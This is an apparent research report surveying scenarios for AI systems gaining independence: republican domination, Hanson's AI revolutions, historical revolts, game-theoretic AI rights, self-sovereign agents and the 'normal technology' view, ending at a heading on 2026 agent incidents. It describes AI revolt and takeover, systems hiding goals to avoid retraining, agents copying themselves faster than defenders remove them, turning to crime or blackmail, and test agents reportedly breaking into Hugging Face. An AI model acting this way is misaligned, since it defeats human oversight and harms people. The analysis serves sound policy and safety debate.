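Even people who stayed rich and safe might not be free. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) bases this objection on republicanism as developed by the philosopher Philip Pettit. On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to respect the interests of those it affects. A party can dominate another without using this power. For example, a kind owner may let a pet roam the house freely, but could stop allowing it at any time.

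Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks humans would fail this test with a superintelligence because they would have a strong reason to please it, as cats and dogs please the people who feed them.

Sparrow argues that people would not be free under a superintelligence even if it acted only after listening to what they want, because they must also be able to stop a ruler who fails to convince them, and they could not stop a superintelligence. They would not be free even if the system never wanted to harm anyone, because it could still harm them if it came to want to. They would be free only if its design made it unable to act against them. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, and warns that fixing the system's motives would also fix any mistake in its idea of what is good for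 people. He concludes that people who take superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

The strongest reply is that he imagines a single power that nobody can resist, while Hanson expects many AI systems with different interests under a common law. No citizen today could defeat the army either, but on Pettit's account citizens can still be free if they can effectively challenge what the state does. Humans might keep that ability as a small minority if AI systems held one another to the law. But their rights would then depend on courts and police enforcing rulings against powerful AI systems, and humans who supplied neither labour nor soldiers would have little power to insist on this.

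Someone could also accept that humans would be less free and still think the exchange worthwhile. Barnett expects faster AI progress to bring medical advances that could save billions of lives, and a person with a fatal illness might gladly accept a kind master in return for a cure. Sparrow allows that some circumstances could justify the exchange. But it would also bind everyone else, including people not yet born, and they might have no way to get out of it.

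## Secession and revolt by subordinate AI systems

In this model of the transition, AI systems that used to take orders from humans stop taking them, much as a colony breaks away from an empire, and then live alongside their former owners. The systems might not need to conquer humanity or outgrow it to be free of human authority. How humans fare depends largely on what the systems take with them when they leave.

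### Mild and grabby revolutions

In Quillette, Robin Hanson distinguishes two kinds of AI revolution. In the mild kind, AI systems take ownership of themselves and leave most other property alone. In the "grabbier" kind, a coalition of AI systems and their allies takes other assets too, and most humans might die by violence or starve because they have lost their wealth.

Hanson thinks a mild revolution would cost humans little, because each AI worker would be worth little to its owner. Suppose an AI earns $1.00 an hour, costs $0.40 an hour to run, and works around the clock. Its owner makes $0.60 an hour, or about $5,300 a year. Others who want that profit will make more copies and charge slightly less for them, until pay falls to about $0.40. At $0.41, the owner makes only $88 a year. If a million such systems revolted, their owners would lose $5.3 billion a year at a wage of $1.00 but $88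 million at $0.41.

The cost of running an AI could also rise to match its wage. If chips are scarce, people who want to run more copies will bid up the price of computing, perhaps until an hour of it costs nearly $1.00. The AI's owner again makes almost nothing, and the profit goes to whoever owns the chips. Humans could therefore do well by owning assets other than AI systems, and Hanson thinks they should leave the systems free from the start. This would cost little, and perhaps nothing if free systems worked harder. Enslaving systems that might resent it risks a very destructive revolt, so he thinks the main danger is that people will be too afraid to free them.

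The argument relies on competition between copies. Many leading developers now keep their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. This lets them charge more than the models cost to run, and they need the difference to pay for training. A system that left with its weights and let anyone copy them could ruin its developer even if it took nothing else.

Low wages also make freedom less attractive to the AI. A system that earns $0.40 an hour and spends all of it on computing has nothing left for its own goals. Self-ownership might still satisfy a system that only wanted to avoid retraining, but one that wanted resources would gain almost nothing from a mild revolution and so would have more reason to attempt a grabby one.

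Hanson expects the law and the fear of retaliation to deter grabby revolutions. Carlsmith objects that Hanson assumes these pressures will still work when AI systems have most of the hard power. One reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson by pointing out that AI systems need not side with one another just because they are all AI. The reader compared them to clever people, who could probably defeat everyone else in a fight but have never tried because they don't think of themselves as one group. Another reader answered that if the systems were badly aligned, humans might do no better against several coalitions than against one.

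### Four precedents

In 2026, the economist James Miller published a large collection of historical analogies for AI catastrophe, written with extensive help from AI. One group of them concerns rulers who lost power to soldiers they had bought or hired, including the Mamluks of Egypt. This report adds comparisons with the American colonies, Haiti and Norway, where revolts ended differently. These additions are not drawn from any writer on AI.

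The American colonies had their own assemblies and militias and could feed themselves, but they could not make enough gunpowder. The historian Orlando Stephenson calculated that more than 90 per cent of their powder in the first two and a half years of the war came from abroad, either ready-made or as saltpetre. France supplied much of it, and later sent the troops and ships that made the victory at Yorktown possible in 1781. In *The Men Who Lost America* (2013), Andrew O'Shaughnessy argues that Britain's leaders were more capable than their reputation suggests. Their army captured every major American city at some point but never had enough men to hold the countryside. The war nearly doubled Britain's national debt, but defeat did the country little lasting harm. Within fifteen years it was selling more to the United States than it had sold to the colonies. Americans who had stayed loyal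 to Britain did worse, and Maya Jasanoff estimates that about 60,000 of them left.

In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, about 500,000 enslaved people rose against a much smaller free population in 1791. John Thornton argues that many of them had gained military experience in African wars before their capture. Spain armed some of the rebels, and France accepted the end of slavery partly to win them back. When Napoleon sent an army in 1802 to regain control, yellow fever killed most of it, and a British blockade cut off the survivors. Haiti declared independence in 1804, and its new ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of most of the remaining French colonists, several thousand people. In 1825 French warships forced Haiti to promise 150 million francs in compensation, mainly to former plantation owners.

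The Mamluks were mostly boys from the steppe whom Egypt's Ayyubid sultans bought and trained as elite cavalry. When Sultan al-Salih Ayyub died in 1249, during a crusader invasion, his Mamluks were the best troops in the country. They helped defeat the crusaders, and in 1250 they murdered his son and heir, who had begun to give their posts to his own men. The sultan's widow, Shajar al-Durr, helped them hold the state together. An Ayyubid army from Syria tried to reverse the coup and lost, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517. The coup was a grabby revolution by soldiers whom the regime had treated well. David Ayalon, a leading historian of the Mamluks, found that they were loyal to the master who had bought and freed them and to the comrades who had served him with them, but not to the master's son.

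Norway had shared a king and a foreign policy with Sweden since 1814, but it had its own parliament, courts and army. Its parliament declared the union over in June 1905, and in August Norwegian men voted for separation by 368,208 to 184. Sweden had more than twice as many people, but Norway had spent a decade rearming. Sweden would also have gained little from an expensive war, because Norway brought it almost no revenue. No foreign power fought for Norway, though the great powers wanted a peaceful settlement. Norway agreed to dismantle its newer border forts, and Sweden recognised its independence in October. Ordinary Swedes lost almost nothing in the separation, though their king lost the Norwegian crown. Raymond Lindgren's history of the separation describes how the two countries later grew closer again.

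The former rulers did well when, like the British and the Swedes, they lived elsewhere and had other sources of wealth. The planters of Saint-Domingue lived among the people who revolted and depended on their work. Humans who relied on AI for their food, electricity and defence would be much closer to the planters' position. The Haitian revolt also supports Hanson's warning about resentment, but the Mamluks show that good treatment may not be enough to prevent revolt.

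Miller looked for cases in which armed subordinates turned on their rulers, so his collection can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Such a search would leave out the pope's Swiss Guard, most of whom died defending him in 1527. Miller describes the Janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' slave infantry, as a failed attempt to manufacture loyalty. They killed one sultan and obstructed others, but the corps also served the dynasty for more than four centuries. Miller also mentions Polish soldiers whom Napoleon sent to Saint-Domingue, some of whom joined the rebels. Only a few hundred of about 5,000 settled in Haiti, and most of the rest died of disease. The case is a poor warning about disloyalty, because those who changed sides did so partly because they thought the rebels were right, and most people today would prefer an AI system that acted as they did to one that helped restore slavery.

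### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Unlike human rebels, an AI system with enough chips could run a million copies of itself, so an owner who deleted all but one would have achieved very little. Copying also helps owners, who can restore an obedient version from a backup, or give copies of a system thousands of staged opportunities to rebel and watch what they do. Sultans could not test their Mamluk soldiers this way. The results are less informative, however, if a system can tell that it is being tested.

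Developers also choose which motives to train into AI systems. The closest historical parallels are the Mamluks and the Janissaries, soldiers whose rulers took them from their families as boys and raised them to be loyal. Training shapes an AI system much more thoroughly than upbringing shaped these soldiers, but developers cannot yet reliably tell what motives it has produced. The history therefore doesn't settle whether AI systems would be more or less loyal than the soldiers were.

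AI systems also have no territory. An ocean separated the American colonies from Britain, and Norway had a border with Sweden. AI systems run on chips that somebody owns, so a system that leaves one owner has to find another host. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, argue that an AI agent could still have a kind of sovereignty without land or recognition by any state. It would hold the only keys to its own money and run on a network that no single party could switch off. They argue that its degree of sovereignty would depend on how well the network resists interference.

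### Rights as a way to prevent a revolt

Sweden and Norway avoided war because both expected to do better without one. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that the law could give humans and AI systems the same expectation. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights, and the argument does not depend on whether AI can suffer.

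They start with a game between humans and AI systems of roughly human ability, which are strong enough to resist but could lose. Today an AI system is its owner's property. A company will want to retrain or delete a system that pursues the wrong goals, and the state will support the company. A system that foresees this has a reason to strike first. Each side can attack or leave the other alone, with the following illustrative payoffs, the AI systems' first:

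| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans and AI systems both stay peaceful, each side gets 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is therefore better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening AI systems with punishment would not help, because they already expect humans to delete them.

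A law against deleting AI systems would help only with some payoffs. Suppose humans could still make AI systems work for them, but had to treat them well enough to raise the systems' payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lower their own from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI systems would rather obey and get 1,500 than attack and get 1,000, and humans would rather have 3,500 than the 3,000 they get from leaving the systems alone. But if an unopposed attack were worth only 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, giving the AI systems the more than 1,000 they need to prefer obeying would leave humans with less than 3,000. AI systems would also have reason to doubt that humans would follow the law, since humans could profit by breaking it.

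The two sides could not enforce a contract not to attack each other, because if one destroyed the other, nobody would be left to sue. Courts can enforce smaller bargains, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each such trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained just over 5,000, which is more than it could have won by attacking, and it can go on trading.

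This calculation leaves out discounting, or giving later gains less weight. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more trades, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance after each trade that the relationship ends, perhaps because of a new law or a war, the expected total from trade is 3 divided by 0.001, or 3,000, however long the two sides hope to continue. That is still less than the 5,000 from an attack. Trade is worth more only if the chance is below 0.06 per cent or the trades become more valuable over time.

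Even with no discounting, war remains possible, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by continuing to trade. Contract rights therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which both sides prefer peace as long as each trusts the other to keep it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models conflict between humans and AI as this kind of game from the start. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by giving the two sides shared expectations of how each will behave.

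Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. In one experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before the First World War, which Salib and Goldstein themselves mention as a possible case of a state attacking before its rival grew too strong. Humans who watched AI improve every month would face the same temptation to attack early.

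### What humans could offer

Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal fails if humans have nothing to trade. Humans own the land, chips and power stations now, but once they have sold what AI systems want, peace depends on the value of human labour. Salib and Goldstein argue that this labour could stay valuable even if AI were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can either do $1,000 worth of research or answer 100 letters, while a person can answer 10 letters but do no useful research. Answering 10 letters would take the AI system six minutes, in which it could have done $100 worth of research, so it would gain by paying a person anything less than $100 to answer them.

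Human labour keeps its value only while AI time is scarce. If anyone can run another copy of an AI system for $0.40 an hour, that copy can answer 10 letters in six minutes for 4 cents, and nobody will pay a person more than that for the same work. Cheap copying makes AI systems inexpensive to free, but it would also leave humans with very little to offer them. Human labour would keep its value for longer if a shortage of chips kept AI labour expensive.

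Rights could also hasten the displacement of humans. Property rights would give AI systems a legal way to build up the wealth needed to overtake humans peacefully. Trade might make AI systems so strong that they no longer needed it. Salib and Goldstein's basic game omits this danger because its payoffs stay the same from round to round.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI systems should have an inalienable right to own their weights and the computing power they need to exist. It asks why a superintelligence would keep its side of the agreement once it had these rights. One of its answers is that AI systems would also need protection from one another. This would give them a reason to keep some agreement among themselves, but that agreement could leave humans out. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) tries to reconcile AI rights with safety by weighing rights against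 each other and requiring due process. A fair hearing before a shutdown would give a harmless system less to fear, but the delay might allow a dangerous one to escape.

### Would legal freedom make AI more honest?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett argues that the first AI systems with goals of their own will probably be too weak to take over the world, but will have reason to hide those goals for fear of retraining. A system that could legally earn money and spend it on its own goals would have less reason to hide them. In his example, an AI system of roughly human ability that wants only as many paperclips as possible would do better to buy or manufacture them than to steal them, because people might switch it off for stealing. Barnett would combine such freedoms with controls on AI. He also thinks people would lose little from the policy if AI turned out well aligned,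 since the systems could give their earnings to people.

One reader compared this to preventing burglary by giving burglars the money, because whatever the law allows, an AI system that would gain from breaking it will look for a way to do so. Barnett replied that people also have different goals but mostly live in peace, and that rational opponents can usually find a bargain that both prefer to fighting.

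The reader answered with the example of an AI system that would double its wealth if a secret pandemic killed the people it had a contract with. Even with a 40 per cent chance of being caught and losing everything, releasing the virus would leave it with 1.2 times its present wealth on average. The only bargain available is for humans to pay it not to release the virus, and it could soon demand more. Barnett had accepted that some AI systems might want to break the law for its own sake, but this one only wants to be richer. Legal freedom would remove the fear of retraining as a reason for deception but leave any other reasons in place, and it would work best with systems weak enough to be caught.

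### Self-sovereign AI

AI systems could also become independent without a revolt or any new rights. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe AI agents that support themselves and that no single person or company can easily shut down. The team, which includes the computer scientist Dawn Song of Berkeley, gives such an agent four traits:

- **Operational independence:** it can work without a human supervising it.
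- **Resource autonomy:** it can earn and spend enough to keep itself running.
- **Persistence:** it can move or copy itself to other computers.
- **Adaptive capability:** it can change its methods and tools when conditions change.

An agent can acquire these traits gradually. At the first of four levels, a human sponsor still pays for everything. At the second, the agent's expected income covers its costs, but its host can shut it down. At the third, the agent starts new copies faster than defenders can remove them. Suppose 100 copies are running and they start five more each day. If defenders remove six a day, the last copy will be gone after 100 days, but if they remove only four, the number will keep growing. At the fourth level, the agent can also rewrite its own methods to get around new obstacles.

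Qu and colleagues assume that the agents pursue goals their developers gave them, such as making money, so none of this requires an AI system to rebel. Someone could launch such an agent for profit or as an experiment and then lose interest in it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in 2026 that he had met people, some of them well funded, who intended to release groups of such agents.

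Some existing agents have a few of these traits. Hu and Rong describe Truth Terminal, a chatbot that obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its supporters launched a cryptocurrency that was briefly worth $1 billion. On Spore.fun, agents hold their own money, create successors, and issue tokens to pay their costs. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) reports that some lines of these agents have died out under market pressure. According to Qu and colleagues, most such agents depend on a single source of income, usually speculative tokens.

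Agents may find it harder to support themselves through ordinary work. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which an advanced agent completed only 2.5 per cent of realistic freelance projects. AI has improved greatly since then, but they also note that no comprehensive benchmark compares agents' earnings with their costs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 lacked persistence, because they kept running on OpenAI's computers and never copied themselves elsewhere.

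If Hanson is right about wages, self-sovereign agents will often be poor. Ball also expects competition for online work to push their pay down to subsistence, and fears that many would turn to crime because it can pay much better. Agents could steal money by hacking, or search large datasets for secrets to use for blackmail.

### Ban them or identify them?

Ball thinks self-sovereign AI is inevitable, while Qu and colleagues call it a near-term possibility. Ball opposes a total ban because it would shut law-abiding agents out of legal work and push them towards crime, much as drug prohibition has made the drug trade more violent. He would rather let lawful agents trade and take action against criminal ones.

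To tell them apart, Ball wants every agent to have a persistent identifier, similar to an American's Social Security number. If an agent works for someone, others should be able to trace it to that person, but people should still be able to speak anonymously online. An agent without an owner would have its own identity. If it committed crimes, legitimate businesses could refuse to deal with it and authorities could freeze its assets. Ball would also restrict what ownerless agents can do in the physical world, such as buying houses or operating bulldozers.

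A ban on ownerless AI agents might work better than drug prohibition if companies enforced it by refusing to rent them computing power. People can grow or make many drugs in small, hidden places, whereas the most capable agents need a lot of computing power, much of it in large data centres. Ball's proposal would need much the same checks on who rents computing power, because the threat of exclusion would do little to deter an agent that could still rent chips after being blacklisted.

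If each copy of an AI system has its own identity, a blacklisted agent could also start again as a new copy with a clean record. Ball considers tying identity to the model instead, so that crimes by some copies could lead to a ban on all of them. He thinks this would encourage AI systems that do AI research to align their successors well. But it would also punish law-abiding copies for crimes they could not prevent, which would weaken their reason to obey the law.

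Someone must also pay for the harm an agent causes. Hu and Rong warn that responsibility could be spread so thinly among designers, computer owners and investors that nobody is accountable. Qu and colleagues discuss giving agents a limited legal identity, so that courts could fine them, seize their money or require them to carry insurance. Because people might use this to shift blame onto an agent with no money, Qu and colleagues would also keep those who enable or profit from the agent liable.

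Ball says that nobody is close to building the identity system he wants. *NostrAgent* (2026) proposes a design that lets agents prove who they are without a central registry and vouch for one another, at a cost meant to discourage fake identities. But the design puts a human operator in control of each identity, so it does not cover agents that have no operator. Those agents would have little reason to identify themselves unless companies refused to rent computing power to unidentified agents, and a few companies that didn't require identification might be enough to keep them running.

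## AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, do not expect a single transition that humanity must survive. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, not that it is unimportant. They present this as the most likely middle course and do not try to predict what comes after it.

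### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three things that people often lump together as AI progress. Methods are techniques, such as large language models, that make AI more capable. Applications are the products that companies make from them. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and most of the benefit comes later, as people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause sudden economic growth.

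AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat every human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. But that loop took over two decades, because a car that learns from its mistakes on real roads can kill someone. Other work has different obstacles. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is not written down, privacy rules limit what it can share, and new medical or economic knowledge often requires experiments on people.

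Benchmarks measure AI methods, but Narayanan and Kapoor think people misread them as measuring usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, which mainly tests the kind of recall that language models are good at. Preparing a legal filing matters much more to a law firm, but it is hard to score because it has no single right answer.

Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk divide adoption into two stages and match each stage to a suitable measure:

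| Stage | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps professionals |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys of use |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Economic statistics |

### What electrification required

Edison's first central power stations opened in 1882, but electricity hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years. The economist Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when people were asking why computers had not made the economy more productive.

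In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts near the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand close to a shaft, whether or not that suited the work. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. They kept the shafts, belts and building, so they gained little.

The large gains came from giving each machine its own small electric motor. Factories took decades to do this, as Newport notes in *On the Dynamo and Email*, though it looks obvious in hindsight. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could use a lighter, single-storey building and arrange its machines in the order the work required. Managers had to discover good layouts by trial and error, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained them. Many owners also had old factories that still ran well, and saw no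 reason to scrap them early. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity then rose quickly in the 1920s.

Steam power was also slow to benefit the economy. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited in an IMF article (2025), found that its gains came only after 1830, more than 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Until then, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to make much difference.

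AI differs from electricity in ways that could make the delay shorter. A company can start using a new model on the day it is released, without rewiring anything. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but think it removes only one of many steps and speeds up diffusion only slightly. Unlike a dynamo, AI may also be able to advise a company on how to reorganise. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) asks whether AI will turn out like the light bulb, which raised productivity once, or like the dynamo or the microscope, whose effects on growth lasted longer. If AI helps people make discoveries, as the microscope did, and some of those discoveries improve AI, then electrification is an incomplete guide to AI's effects.

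*AI is not normal technology* makes the related objection that slow early effects do not show that AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies. This is logically correct. The history of earlier technologies gives us reason to expect a delay between a capability and its economic effects, but we can't infer from it how large those effects will eventually be.

### Why they reject the idea of superintelligence

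Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they object to the picture of a single scale of intelligence with mice near the bottom, humans above them and AI far above both, because nobody can define or measure such a scale across species. They argue that the important property is power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, thanks to better knowledge and tools. Since AI is one of those tools, the fair comparison is between an AI system and people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which the system could be more intelligent than those people, so they call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

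Chess is an awkward case for this view, since a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than follow its moves. "AI as Normal Technology" attributes this to speed and argues that few important tasks reward speed so heavily. In many tasks, chance limits how well anyone can do, and the paper argues that skilled people are already close to that limit. It makes two testable predictions: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

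Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, replied that evolution never selected our ancestors for accurate forecasting, so humans are unlikely to be near the limit of forecasting ability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they meant people with training, data and tools, including AI, and that biology doesn't fix what such people can do. This answer defends the comparison between humans and AI but makes it less reassuring, because a team that simply passes on its AI's advice will forecast as well as the AI without being in control.

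The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results don't strictly contradict the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that people often give to charity willingly. But they make it harder to believe that skilled people are close to the limit of persuasion in general.

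### People as supervisors

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as AI takes over more tasks, a growing share of human work will consist of controlling it. Something similar happened in factories, where people once did most of the work by hand and now program robots, watch production lines and deal with breakdowns. They also expect people to spend more time specifying what they want, which is already a large part of outsourcing a software project. In a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Yascha Mounk and Narayanan discuss what would remain once AI had automated every task that people can specify precisely.

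To control AI systems, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions, and the security principle of "least privilege", which gives a system only the access it needs for its task. Control in this sense does not require a person to approve every action, and they doubt that such a requirement would survive competition.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge of AI mainly because of market forces, since badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. The self-driving car company Waymo had a reputation for caution and did better than its rivals. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they describe social media as a case where market forces failed. The harm from a recommendation algorithm is harder to trace than the harm from a car crash, so companies had less reason to prevent it.

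The optimism of "AI as Normal Technology" depends on how often AI's mistakes will be visible and costly to the company that makes them. AI laboratories are a discouraging example, since their staff already review only a tiny fraction of what their agents do. The essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it needs a separate analysis. This is a large omission, because armies have some of the strongest reasons to give up supervision for speed, and several of the coup scenarios depend on automated weapons.

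### The evidence from 2026

The theory predicts that firms will adopt AI gradually, and so far they have. The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026, based on the same Census Bureau question each time (discussed in Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026). At that pace, half of all firms would use AI by early 2031 and four fifths by 2036. This is slow by the standards of AI 2027 but faster than the spread of electric motors through factories. Firms that report using AI could be doing anything from drafting emails with a chatbot to rebuilding the whole business, so these figures measure early adoption and are a poor guide to adaptation.

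McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share that reported any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent.

Software development provides the clearest support for this view. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. The steps that AI had not sped up much, probably including testing and finding out what users need, limited output, as Amdahl's law implies. We would expect this kind of gap from Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between methods and applications.

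Narayanan and Kapoor allow methods to improve at any speed, so near-perfect benchmark scores neither refute nor support their theory. For example, on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent on a corrected version in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

Revenue is harder to reconcile with the view of AI as normal technology, because it measures what customers pay and is therefore evidence about adoption. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, as Sherwood News reported, and $40 billion by August 2026, according to The Business Times. The best explanation consistent with this view is that growth from a small base looks dramatic. Even $40 billion is only a little over 0.1 per cent of American GDP, and companies may not benefit from what they spend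 on AI. This is reasonable for now, but three more doublings would bring OpenAI's revenue to about 1 per cent of GDP.

The normal technology view must also account for agents that work on long tasks autonomously, since the 2025 essay called unreliability a major barrier to useful agents. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had neither released the code nor checked whether the agents had copied existing work. But they accepted that there was mounting evidence that agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

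Narayanan and Kapoor have since argued that such agents still leave important work to people, in essays including *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026) and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026). Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested the second essay's claim in two case studies, giving agents questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much, and the finding may not last, as the "yet" in the essay's title implies.

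### What would count against them

News about AI capabilities can hardly refute this theory. The guide says that neither the disappointing release of GPT-5 nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence was arriving, shortly after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help. Common Dreams reports in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* that nobody had verified the proof. Narayanan and Kapoor would not have to change their forecast even if the proof were correct.

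Recursive self-improvement is where Narayanan and Kapoor differ most from people who expect an intelligence explosion. Alexander regards it as a central question and was surprised that they barely discussed it. They reply that a better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the AI system, such as slow experiments, regulation and people's habits. But they acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything. When the AI 2027 team asked what they expected the world to look like in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025, and they declined to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045. The two sides have debated several times, and in 2025 they began drafting a statement of what they agree on.

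The best tests of the theory concern how people use AI. A sharp rise in productivity across many industries within a year or two of a new capability would contradict the theory directly. So would companies rapidly handing consequential decisions to AI without much oversight, which the 2025 essay said had not happened. AI that clearly beat the best human teams at political forecasting would undermine the argument about superintelligence. A commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would significantly change his view if a general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The report is second-hand, and people could disagree about what "worked" means.

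Even if the normal-technology view passed every economic test, that would not settle how dangerous misuse could be. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. So can an AI system that escapes from a laboratory, or an executive who misuses one inside it. Most American firms do not use AI, which is good evidence against a sudden economic transformation but almost no evidence about these cases.

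### Resilience instead of restriction

For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to restrict who can build or obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on models that anyone can download.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues against restricting access to powerful AI, partly because restrictions are hard to enforce. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the leading models within months. The paper also argues that restrictions leave the world dependent on a few models, so that a single flaw could affect everyone who uses them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

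"AI as Normal Technology" questions whether developers can make a model that is impossible to misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a sender who is advertising a product from one who is stealing passwords. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the attack no matter who wrote the message. For biological weapons, the paper recommends controlling dangerous materials and equipment. It also recommends that defenders have powerful AI, so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers exploit them.

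Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals, including early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, would help under any forecast. Others could help under one forecast but do harm under another. For example, releasing models openly would spread power more widely if AI is normal technology, but could make a superintelligence impossible to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict and recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course.

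The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their economic argument but not this one. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asks whether AI is normal. According to their reply, he thinks that AI's dangers can surprise even its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government powers to keep some products off the market. They answer that such powers restrict people who have done no harm, often based on predictions, and can bypass democratic procedures. They don't reject every restriction, and they regard American export controls on chips as a modest one. They warn that governments that neglect resilience now may have to use harsher and less effective measures later.

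"AI as Normal Technology" argues that organisations adopt new technology slowly, which makes resilience harder to achieve than the paper suggests. Hospitals, power companies and governments will adopt AI defences as slowly as they adopt everything else, while attackers face no such delay. The paper's companion guide mentions that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from failing to modernise it is obvious.

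## The 2026 agent incidents read through each model

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this. The same month, agents in a British government test tried to deceive strangers on the internet. Supporters of each model can find evidence for it in these events, but they also have something awkward to explain.

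### The attack on Hugging Face

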